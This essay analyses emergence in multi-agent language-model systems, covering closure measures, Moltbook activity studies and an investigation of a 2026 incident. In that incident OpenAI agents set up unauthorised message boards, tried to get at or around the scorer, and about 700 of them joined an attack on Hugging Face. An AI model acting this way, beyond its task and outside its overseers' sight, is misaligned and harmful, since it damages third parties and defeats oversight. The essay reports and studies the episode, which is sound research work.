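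These probabilities are the same whichever 30 agents are on the plus side. Fifty agents can divide between two opinions in about 10¹⁵ ways, but m has only 51 possible values, and its current value is enough to calculate the probabilities of the next one. So m is closed, which is a probabilistic version of Carroll and Parola's condition that summarising and moving forward in time can be done in either order.

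But both equations come directly from the rule for a single agent, so the agents' behaviour determines the group's law. The group has a law of its own only in the sense that anyone can use it without knowing what each agent thinks.

Closure doesn't require interaction either. Rosas and colleagues give the example of the Ehrenfest model, in which gas molecules hop at random between two chambers. The number of molecules in a chamber is closed, although no molecule affects another. An opinion group with β = 0, where agents ignore one another, is exactly this model with a hopping probability of one half.

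A system can also have several closed variables at once. If the agents have no bias towards either side, the size of the majority, |m|, is closed as well, because a 30-to-20 split develops the same way whichever side is ahead. With a bias, |m| is no longer closed, because a majority for the favoured side is more stable. Rosas and colleagues show that closed descriptions always form a hierarchy like this one, from the full detail at the bottom to a constant at the top.

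All of this assumes that the agents follow the same rule. Suppose that ten of the 50 agents never change their minds. If all ten are among the 30 on the plus side, the plus side tends to grow (it gains a member with probability 0.28 and loses one with probability 0.12). If all ten are on the minus side, the plus side tends to shrink (0.14 against 0.19). The current m is the same in both cases, so m alone doesn't determine how the group tends to change. Tracking the stubborn and the flexible agents separately restores closure but makes the description longer. The same should apply to groups that mix different models.

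### Neighbours and memories

Closure usually fails when agents respond only to their neighbours. For example, twelve agents might form a ring, with six holding one opinion and six the other. At every step the program picks one agent at random. If its two neighbours agree, the agent adopts their opinion. Otherwise it keeps its own.

If the six agents holding each opinion sit together, no agent has two neighbours of the opposite opinion, and the group never changes. If the two opinions alternate around the ring, every agent does, and whichever one is picked will switch. m starts at 0 in both cases, but it stays there in the first and changes at the first step in the second. If the two arrangements are equally likely, knowing the arrangement as well as m gives exactly 1 bit more information about the next value of m than knowing m alone, so D = 1.

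A natural fix is to also track the number of neighbouring pairs that disagree, which is 2 in the first ring and 12 in the second. This usually helps but is only approximate, because rings with the same m and the same number of disagreeing pairs can still develop differently.

Memory is less of a problem if it is shared. If each agent responds to the average of m over the last five steps, predicting the next value takes the last five values, not just the current one. m still counts as closed because the definition allows predictions from its past values. Private memories, as in the letter game, are a bigger problem because the history of the success rate doesn't show which agent experienced what.

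One can restore closure here too by counting how many agents hold each possible memory, as Flint and colleagues do in their equation. The current counts are enough to predict later ones because partners are drawn at random. With two words there are 1,365 counts, which greatly simplifies the description of 10,000 agents. The counts barely simplify the description of 24 agents, since they omit only which agent holds which memory.

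Itkin turned these conditions into predictions about when a simple rule can approximate a society of language-model agents. If every agent responds to the same group-wide signal, the error of a rule based on the average agent comes from sampling noise and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. If each community sees its own signal, the error shrinks only as the number of communities grows, however large each community gets. If agents respond to their neighbours, the error depends on how many connections each agent has.

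Itkin also gave each simulated household its own slightly wrong reading of the shared signal, using responses fitted to decisions by a DeepSeek model. For consumption, where the response was nearly a straight line, the predicted error kept falling until the group had about 25,000 members. For the decision to work, where the response levels off at high values of the signal, the error stayed at about 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200, because the average of many curved responses differs from the response to the average signal.

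This last failure shows a flaw in the stand-in, but not necessarily in the macro variable. If the misreadings are independent and redrawn each time, averaging the curve over them gives a corrected rule that still needs only the group's current state.

### Which grouping, and which interventions?

The simplest objection is that the results depend on how one groups the states. In the four-state example, grouping D with A and B with C gives an EI of only 0.08 bits. Four states allow 15 groupings, and eight allow 4,140. A group of four agents, each with two possible letters, has 16 states, which allow more than ten billion groupings, so nobody can try them all for any interesting group.

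Hoel chooses the grouping by calculation. He discards groupings that misrepresent how the detailed system moves, which rules out putting A with D, and then looks for the one with the largest gain. For bigger systems he uses shortcuts, including one adapted from *Dynamical Reversibility* that estimates the gain from the detailed transition probabilities without a search. This answers the objection that the grouping is arbitrary, but it doesn't settle what counts as the detailed description. Anyone can add an unrelated coin toss to a system's description, and the 2025 score then rises when one groups the coin away again, as with the repeater and the coin-tosser.

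A more serious objection concerns the interventions. Hoel assumes that all states should be set equally often, and he cites Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee, and Scott Aaronson, among the critics of this assumption. The experimenter sets D a quarter of the time in the detailed description of the four-state system, but half the time in the grouped one. If both descriptions use the grouped weights (1/2 for D and 1/6 each for A, B and C), EI is 1 bit in both, and if both use the detailed weights, it is 0.81 bits in both. Using the same weights removes the gain because grouping can never increase the mutual information between two variables if their probabilities stay the same.

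For opinion groups the effect would be very large. If we set 50 agents to every possible list of opinions equally often, almost all the lists are close to an even split, and unanimity comes up about twice in 10¹⁵ trials. If we instead set m to each of its 51 values equally often, unanimity comes up in 4% of trials. Comparing the two levels would therefore mean comparing two quite different experiments. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst has likewise questioned whether a gain in effective information is evidence about causes rather than about our descriptions of them.

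Hoel replies that scientists ordinarily weight the states at each level equally. Someone testing whether a switch controls a light tries "on" and "off" equally often, and doesn't weight them by the number of atoms involved. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) adds that the gain appears in every measure of causation it examined. It accepts that overall EI shows no gain when states are weighted by their observed frequencies, but argues that mutual information under those weights isn't traditionally a causal measure.

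Hoel also says that the 2025 score can rise even if both levels use the observed frequencies. This is correct, but it is a weaker answer than it seems. In the four-state example, with the same weights at both levels, the score rises from 0.41 to 0.81. The information is 0.81 bits at both levels, and the score doubles because this amount is divided by log₂ 4 = 2 before grouping and by log₂ 2 = 1 after. Hoel's alternative score avoids this division by using the average probability that a cause produces its effect. That probability rises from 0.5 to 1, partly because "one of A, B and C" is an easier effect to guarantee than A.

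The gain seems best understood as efficiency. The grouped description predicts what happens next equally well with fewer distinctions, which is a good reason to use it but not evidence of an additional cause. *What Is a Macrostate?* defines emergence roughly this way, as a coarser description whose variables one can predict more efficiently. Hoel would find this inadequate because he thinks macroscales add causal power that the detailed scale lacks. But he concedes that causal emergence vanishes if every detailed state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to.

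This concession matters for simulated agents because including the random draws in the detailed description removes all the noise. A gain can then come only from different states leading to the same one. Whether a group shows causal emergence may therefore depend on whether the random-number generator counts as part of the group.

Closure avoids the problem of interventions to some extent, because m is closed whatever the starting probabilities. But closure is too easy to satisfy. A group that has settled on M for good has a closed macro variable, because the letter never changes. An agent that tosses a coin every round has one too. Rosas and colleagues classify such cases as trivial, since the ε-machine has only one state. Hoel objects that closure shows only that a macro description is valid, not that it contributes anything, and the 2025 review *Emergence* finds it unclear how the closures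 relate to novelty.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later work in Hoel's tradition that also requires the macro variable to predict the detailed state to a given accuracy. m predicts that state very well when the group is unanimous, because it then determines every agent's opinion, but badly at an even split, which 50 agents can produce in about 126 trillion ways.

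### Use on language-model agents

Little work seems to apply these measures to groups of language-model agents. Riedl and Rosas report only tests of synergy for such groups. Hoel suggests using his theory on AI systems, but he means the inside of a neural network. Itkin comes closest, since the error he predicts depends directly on whether summarising and then moving forward in time gives the same result as doing the two in the opposite order. However, he tested this mostly on fitted stand-ins, not on live agents.

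Closure would be easy to test directly in opinion groups. A researcher could prepare many groups with the same m but different arrangements, histories or mixtures of models, run each for one step, and check whether the next m differs across groups by more than chance. Groups that exchange free text are much harder to test, because the researcher first has to decide what to measure and because, as Rosas and colleagues admit, large ε-machines are difficult to estimate from data.

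## Human steering as a rival explanation on the agent network Moltbook

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the agents' prompts, so they knew what the agents had been told to do. On an open network, outsiders rarely know this. Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, works like Reddit, with posts, replies, votes and topic communities called submolts, but only AI agents are supposed to take part. Within days, agents there had claimed to be conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Many observers saw this as emergence, while critics suspected that people were behind much of it.

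### How agents post and who controls them

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program on the owner's computer that wakes the agent at set intervals, known as its heartbeat. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Every agent gets the same checklist, and Moltbook can change it at any time.

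According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner can also tell the agent to post something specific. For a while, people could post without having an agent. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, and the news site 404 Media reported that people could use it to post under any agent's name.

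The number of people involved is unclear. Wiz found about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) linked to agent profiles, nearly all with a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no description, and one person can open many accounts. The two counts also cover different sets of agents, so both may be right.

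De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, report that the number of agents active per week on Moltbook peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that. By early October, the site still received about 10,000 posts a day but gained only a few tens of new active agents.

### Patterns shared with Reddit

De Marzo and colleagues have the largest dataset, with 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents up to 6 October. They looked for statistical patterns known from human communities. One is a heavy tail, in which very large values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. The simplest case is a power law, where the share of posts with x comments is proportional to x^(−α).

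For posts with at least 100 comments, α was 2.22, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 on Reddit. At an α of 2.22, about 1 in 17 of these posts has at least 1,000 comments. At 1.8, it would be about 1 in 6. Over the full eight months, a lognormal curve, which is also heavy-tailed, fits better than a power law. Community sizes were also heavy-tailed.

De Marzo and colleagues take such patterns as a sign that agents may show complex emergent behaviour like that of human groups. They attribute the patterns to agents following majorities and favouring popular content. They cite *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026), in which simple copying models reproduced heavy tails on a public wiki.

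A heavy tail requires very little, however. In a model that Herbert Simon published in 1955, adapted here to a website, each new item is a post with probability p and otherwise a comment. The comment lands on an existing post with probability proportional to one plus the number of comments already there. The exponent is then

α = 1 + 1/(1 − p).

Posts make up about 18% of the Moltbook data, which gives α = 2.21. De Marzo and colleagues excluded posts that spam bots had flooded, and without those the share is about 30% and α is about 2.4. The match is rough, and the model is unrealistic because its old posts keep attracting comments, whereas most Moltbook posts stop getting them within hours. But the model produces a similar tail even though nobody in it reads anything. A feed that shows popular posts more often could have the same effect, so the tail is not evidence that agents respond to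 what others write.

De Marzo and colleagues also measured how much a post's number of comments grows in half an hour, relative to the comments it already has. This relative growth falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the post's age (the fitted exponent is −1.23), as it does on Twitter. The 1/t pattern alone doesn't show that attention fades, because if comments arrived at a constant rate, the relative growth over an interval Δ would be Δ/(t − Δ), which is also close to 1/t. Separate data on how long posts stay active do show that attention fades.

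Moltbook differs most clearly from Reddit in its votes. A discussion ten times as long has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook (an exponent of 0.79). De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, the author's standing, the timing of votes or contentious content could explain this difference, and none did.

They didn't test for repeated commenting. If an agent can vote once on a post but comment many times, comments will outgrow votes wherever a few agents write most of the comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 58,747 threads, about 11% of those with comments, in which one agent other than the post's author dominated with five or more comments.

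### Do agents respond to one another?

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days and concluded that Moltbook has the form of a social network without the function. Among posts with comments, half received the first one within 55 seconds, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. Only 3.3% of the links between commenters and authors were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Two other studies with different data found 1.1% and 2.9%, so the low share of mutual links is well supported.

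Other results depend on which threads a study counts. In 85.6% of the threads that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, no reply received a reply. De Marzo and colleagues found the same in only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments. The typical thread has two commenters and little chance to branch, and Zerhoudi and colleagues also missed some nested replies. The two results are compatible, and both datasets show shallow discussions.

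*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents learn from one another, using 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. The researchers measured how similar two posts were by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If agents learn from votes, an agent's next ten posts should move towards its best-rated recent posts and away from its worst-rated ones. The movement was close to zero and looked the same when the researchers shuffled the ratings.

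They also compared what agents posted before and after commenting on someone else's post. On average, the agents' later posts were no closer to that post than their earlier ones, and the results were similar for random posts from the same day. The researchers then published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential members or notable posts. Only 15 got comments, and only one got valid recommendations.

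These tests cover agents that posted often, over less than two weeks, and they measure the content of new posts. They would not detect an agent that changed its position within a thread or whose only change was to post more often.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *MoltNet*. They followed 148,000 agents to the end of February and report that agents respond strongly to rewards. For each agent, they measured the share of posts that came after its most upvoted one, and they took a share above 50% as a sign that the reward increased posting. This share averaged about 60% for the most popular agents and fell to about 35% for less popular ones.

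They did not compare these figures with chance. If the most upvoted post is equally likely to be any of an agent's n posts, the expected share of posts that come after it is (n − 1)/(2n), which is 33% for three posts and 45% for ten. The lower figure is therefore about what we would expect by chance for agents that post rarely. The 60% is above chance, but it could arise because popular agents had their biggest success early, when the site was busiest.

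Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts less similar to their self-descriptions after their most upvoted post than before it. But similarity also declined with time, from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by its seventh. Posts in a fixed machine format that create units of a crypto token made up 57% of all posts, and 96% of those on 9 February. An agent that earned its upvotes before the surge in these posts and then began writing them would seem to have drifted because of the reward.

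The two studies mostly measure different things, since an agent can post more after a success without imitating it. Their conclusions do conflict over whether feedback changes what agents write. Li and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this question because they compared their results with shuffled ratings.

The evidence on norms is also mixed. In 130 of 189 larger communities, Feng and colleagues found at least one recurring type of post that a language model judged to be a clear norm. These included the token messages, which a script can produce without any social norm. But 305 of the 886 posts that discussed the token messages complained about them. Agents may have objected spontaneously, but they could also have learned to complain about spam from the human text they were trained on, where such complaints are common.

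### What posting times reveal

Li tried to separate human-driven from autonomous activity by the timing of posts. An agent that acts only on its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post irregularly. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

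The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had the five posts that the test requires. The test classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as ambiguous. The agents classified as human-influenced therefore make up just under a tenth of all the agents in the data.

The test is easy to fool. The invented agents in this table all post without any human prompting:

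| Posting pattern | Coefficient | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| At every four-hour check-in | 0 | Autonomous |
| At half of the check-ins, chosen at random | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| At one check-in in ten, chosen at random | 0.95 | Ambiguous |
| At every check-in, for 40 hours at four-hour intervals and 40 hours at half-hour intervals | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
| Every four hours, 30 times, plus one gap of 44 hours | 1.34 | Human-influenced |

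The last two patterns are realistic. On 5 February, in the middle of Li's study, Moltbook told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. According to Li, the site was also offline for about 44 hours after the security breach. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second but does not mention removing this gap.

Missing posts also distort the intervals. Li calls the collection of posts complete up to 10 February, but Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 token messages on 9 February alone.

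Real agents show the same problem. Among the 100 busiest agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 99 had irregular timing, although most acted every few minutes or faster and one typically acted every 0.012 seconds. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents every 20 minutes but sometimes restarted them by hand when technical limits interrupted them. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists other causes of irregularity, such as replies to mentions or a laptop shutting down. It argues that irregular timing doesn't prove human authorship, even though regular timing can prove automation.

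Li relies mainly on the shutdown to validate the test. When the site came back, all agents needed new login credentials, and 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, "compared to 36.9% overall". Li concludes that human-influenced agents returned first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li gives the overall figure as 54.8% and writes that the heartbeat-driven agents returned first. Li's start and end times for the shutdown are also about 68 hours apart, not 44, and the data of Li and colleagues show 19,753 active agents on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. Since every owner had to log in again, it also isn't clear which group should have returned first.

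Two other signs of human influence, promotional language and suspicious owner accounts, showed no association with timing. Li treats them as independent kinds of evidence, but the lack of association also means that neither supports the timing test. The 15.3% is useful as a rough minimum for automated posting among the classified agents, but the 54.8% is not a reliable estimate of human influence. Even the regular agents may have been following their owners' instructions about what to write.

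The evidence for one bot farm is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li collected up to 5 February, and they posted almost all of theirs on that date. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. That suggests a single script ran all four accounts, even if each had its own owner on X.

### The viral episodes

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines. For each, Li searched for the first post with certain keywords, checked when that author posted, and measured how the theme's share of posts changed after the shutdown.

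| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall in share | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

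The best-supported conclusion is that Moltbook's own instructions can explain why agents called their owners "my human". The instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, so there is no need to assume that agents invented the phrase or that owners asked for it.

The four "human" verdicts are weaker because the timing of an author's posts over two weeks doesn't show whether a person prompted a particular post. The first keyword match also may not be the source of what later went viral. For consciousness, the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

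The fall after the shutdown is ambiguous too, because a theme's share also drops when other kinds of posts increase. The "my human" theme fell more than three of the four themes that Li attributes to people, although Li attributes it to the platform's instructions.

As more direct evidence, Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed on the site. This is good reason to distrust those screenshots, but it doesn't show who started each theme.

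Even if a person wrote the first post about consciousness, that wouldn't explain the 14,783 posts and comments on the theme. Agents may have picked it up from one another, or models may tend to write about it regardless of what other agents post. About 88% of these were new posts rather than replies, which fits either explanation.

### Moltbook's own instructions

Moltbook itself also steers agents, which the debate about owners can obscure. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to compare behaviour before and after six changes. On 8 February, Moltbook limited what agents could do on their first day, and new agents' average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist around 1 March, the number of posts fell by 48%.

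These comparisons have no control group, and some of the effects may have other causes. After the 5 February change in check-in times, the share of posts that received a comment fell from 90% to 32%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to a sharp rise in new posts. But Li's four accounts, which had been commenting on new posts within minutes, stopped at about the same time.

Still, a shared checklist from one server is hard to reconcile with the strict definition of emergence in social physics, which excludes coordination by a central institution. The checklist does not specify what agents write or whom they answer, so any emergence would have to appear in those choices. The best-controlled study found little sign that agents influence one another in either.

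### Which explanations remain for the human-like patterns

A heavy tail could come from several sources, and the studies exclude only parts of each:

| Possible source | Evidence against it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the feed | Li: 86% of first contacts were through posts with fewer than 10 upvotes | Newest-first order, or ranking that matters only for the largest threads |
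| Posting schedules | De Marzo and colleagues: posts from seven different months stayed active for similar lengths of time | An effect common to all schedules |
| Owners' prompts | De Marzo and colleagues: there is too much activity for people to direct each action | Standing instructions in owners' files |
| Imitation of Reddit | De Marzo and colleagues: upvotes grow differently | Imitation in what agents write |

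De Marzo and colleagues also left out the five communities that every agent joins by default, so automatic membership doesn't explain the tail in community sizes. Their disagreement with Li about human control is smaller than it seems, because an owner can influence an agent without directing each of its actions.

Nobody has properly tested whether agents on Moltbook are imitating Reddit. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how agents on Moltbook talk about their identity, calls the lack of a comparison with a human platform its most important gap. Such a comparison would show which patterns are peculiar to agents. If Moltbook closely matched Reddit, however, the agents could have learned the shared patterns from Reddit, or both sites could produce them in the same way.

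Moltbook could settle some of these questions from its own records. For each post, it would have to release the time the agent last downloaded the checklist, which would help separate scheduled check-ins from other visits. It would also have to release the feed the agent had just received, the ranking rules in force and the exact times of outages. Coded network addresses would help researchers group accounts that probably belong to one person without identifying that person. Moltbook could also measure the effect of ranking directly by showing some agents a feed in random order.

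Moltbook can't release the owners' files and private prompts because those are on the owners' computers, though some owners might volunteer them. Researchers could also run their own agents, prompt some by hand and leave others alone, and check how often a test such as Li's tells them apart. Finding out whether the agents are imitating Reddit would still require a model trained without Reddit data.

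## Unplanned coordination among agents at work

Unlike agents on Moltbook, agents at work have a common task. A group of them may become organised simply because they all pursue the same goal and organising helps. Training may also have taught them teamwork. Interaction would then explain only what the goal and the training don't determine, such as who does which job and which habits spread. Two cases from the summer of 2026 left records detailed enough to look for these effects of interaction.

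### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

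Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that one internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also attributes the incident mainly to the research model, and adds that the models ran under reduced safeguards.

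Many agents had a reason to look for help. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way. All the agents installed software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another. On 8 July, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

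PHASEONE10841 concluded in its reasoning (the text a model writes before it acts) that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It was mostly wrong, because the others had found its board and were copying it. But other agents had independently started a separate board about five hours earlier, which PHASEONE10841 didn't know about.

There had also been a board in June. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the software store and erased every message on it. New agents started on the evening of 7 July and built two new boards within a day. They can't have learned to do this from the erased messages, so the tendency to build boards must come from the model, the task or the surroundings.

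Training is a plausible source of the agents' message boards. OpenAI's researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May, and OpenAI has said publicly that agents used them during training. If a board helped agents score better, training would have strengthened the habit. One researcher also said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted requests from one another. Investigating this was outside the agreed scope of METR and Redwood's work.

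The behavior also appears outside cybersecurity tests. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were working on a web-retrieval task. The obvious control is to give the same tasks to a version of the model from before any collaboration training. If that version also built boards, the shared goal and the shared software store would probably be enough to explain them.

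### Who gave the orders

About ten hours after the board opened, it was found by an agent that had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but could use much more computing before its run ended. The agent called itself PHASEONE[big], in which the investigators used brackets to replace a redacted number. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and left the research to it. PHASEONE[big] then wrote that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything", and began assigning work to other agents.

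While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

Nobody had appointed PHASEONE[big], unlike the orchestrator in a designed team. Most assignments came from elsewhere, so it wasn't a central controller either, and other coordinators became more active as its share fell to about 5%. Removing it might have changed little, because other copies of the model could have taken over the role.

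Still, the division of labour partly reflected the budgets OpenAI had set. PHASEONE[big] made some long-running agents "recruiters", which were to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. So agents with large budgets tended to organise, while those with small budgets tended to take the risks. A run in which every agent had the same budget would show whether coordinators still appeared. If they did, repeating the run would show whether the same kind of agent took the role each time or whether it went to whichever agent happened to start first.

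### Habits that spread

The agents developed several common practices over about four days:

| Practice | Problem it addressed | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Starting messages with "zz" | The usual reading tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order | Agents used it consistently on the main board |
| Personal mailboxes | The main list had become too long | At least two apparently separate inventions, then copying |
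| "HOLD" and "VETO" | Agents interfered with one another's work | Agents followed them unevenly |
| Signed messages | An agent had posted under another's name | At least 19 agents published keys, and agents signed 429 messages |

The history of the mailboxes makes it unusually easy to tell invention from imitation. An agent created the first clear one on the evening of 9 July, and nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a different agent had the same problem with the long list. It wrote that mailboxes were "not the existing convention" and that it might introduce them, so it had probably not seen the first one. Another mailbox appeared about eight hours later. Within about seven minutes, an agent had inspected it, written that it would use the new convention, and made its own.

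Copies of one model that face the same problem are likely to find the same solution independently, and the second mailbox suggests that this happened. But the last agent's reasoning shows that it copied the idea from a peer. If the investigators had only counted mailboxes, they could not have told the two processes apart.

A mailbox works better than a long list, so it isn't a convention in the sense of the letter game, where no letter works better than another. Its name is closer to one, because some agents called theirs "MAILBOX" and others "INBOX", and the two labels are about equally good. To find out whether the group was settling on one label, someone would have to count how often new mailboxes used each over time, and compare this with what isolated agents call a mailbox when they invent one.

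"HOLD" and "VETO" are probably inherited patterns, since people use such words when they manage shared projects and the model's training data would have included examples. The words sometimes affected agents' actions. In one team, only a particular agent was supposed to update a shared file, and when the file disappeared, that agent didn't respond. A teammate with a backup hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the backup only when no veto arrived. The missing agent later returned and thanked it. But in another case, an agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did.

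Shared origin also seems to have made communication easier. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed to contain too little context, and they suggest this was because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Studying a group that mixed models from several developers would test this explanation.

### Did agents join because others had joined?

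On 11 July, an agent posted a finding that made the attack on Hugging Face look more promising, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to take part. Among the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, participation rose from about 20% to over 90%.

Agents following the majority could produce this curve, but so could agents responding independently to the same finding, which was available to everyone on the board. If each copy of the model judged the attack worthwhile after reading the finding, nearly all of them would have joined even without seeing how many others had.

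The agents' reasoning gives some support to both explanations. The investigators had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer (the program that would grade their work) or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labelled 25 as joining because another agent had assigned them the work or as part of a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and noting "peers doing it".

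Researchers could separate the two explanations with a harmless task. They would show every agent the same finding and vary how many other agents they say are acting on it, much as De Marzo and colleagues varied the size of the majority. They can't run this test on the main model, because OpenAI deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but only about 5% of the participants ran on it.

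### What the group could do that one agent could not

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. In one case the reason is clear. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not learn how the scorer had treated that answer, but with a board it could arrange for a last report to reach the others after it had stopped. This practice makes sense only in a group, because no agent could have benefited from its own report.

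Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the other milestones are harder to assess without further experiments. They also can't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The group of agents had not found a general way past the scorer by 13 July.

Much of the agents' work was meant to get past a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't make. Within hours, they could work out the secret strings by a shortcut, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine their records and reject any answer obtained that way. Agents could have formed this belief separately, from the same paper, or picked it up from the board, where PHASEONE10841 passed it on to PHASEONE[big] as a fact. Their communication spread the mistake and apparently did nothing to correct it.

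The agents that never found the board could serve as a rough single-agent baseline. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the board, so there should be many others with impossible tasks and similar budgets. Comparing the two groups would show how often a lone agent formed the same belief or gave up. But the investigators' data covered only agents that had used the board.

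### Was it a civilisation?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled his essay on the incident "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes Patel's account of agents that organised "a sprawling project" within days of starting and sacrificed themselves for the "collective". In a personal account also quoted by Clark, Cotra writes that agents often wanted to improve the capabilities of the "swarm" even when this did not help with their own task.

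Others reject the language. Jason Calacanis, the host of This Week in Startups, considers the framing deliberate PR, according to the notes for the episode *Are AI Agents forming "civilizations" or is this just a psy op?* (2026). A reader who commented on Cotra's account, first published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, offers the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and communication was a useful way to do that.

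The simpler explanation accounts for much of the behaviour, including some of the apparent self-sacrifice. Many of the agents that volunteered for risky experiments believed that the scorer would reject their answers anyway. One with a large budget left wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". If an agent expects to lose nothing, even a slight inclination to help is enough to make it volunteer. Others needed to be pushed, including one that promised to run an experiment, tried to delay it by two hours, and agreed again only after another agent told it to honour its commitment.

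But the explanation doesn't cover why the agents were inclined to help. An agent that cares only about its own task has no reason to give up its remaining chances, however small, for agents with other tasks. It would also take what it could from the board and contribute little, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. Training for collaboration could explain the inclination to help, but nobody outside OpenAI has examined that training.

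Venkatesh Rao, in his newsletter Contraptions, finds the evidence stranger than either "AI civilization" or "bad sandbox" suggests. He compares the agents to Cutie, a robot in an Isaac Asimov story. Cutie keeps a power station running because it believes "the Master" demands it. The belief is false, but the robot's behaviour may depend on it. Similarly, agents might need to write about teams and owners to coordinate, even if those words don't explain why the coordination works.

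The teammate with the backup file fits Rao's view, since the words "owner" and "veto" evidently influenced when it acted. One could test how much such words matter by replacing "collective" and "peers" with neutral terms like "other processes" in messages before agents read them. If fewer agents volunteered, the social vocabulary would be helping to cause the behavior as well as describing it.

Most of the records were so long that GPT-5.6 Sol had to analyse them, and Wijk and colleagues warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

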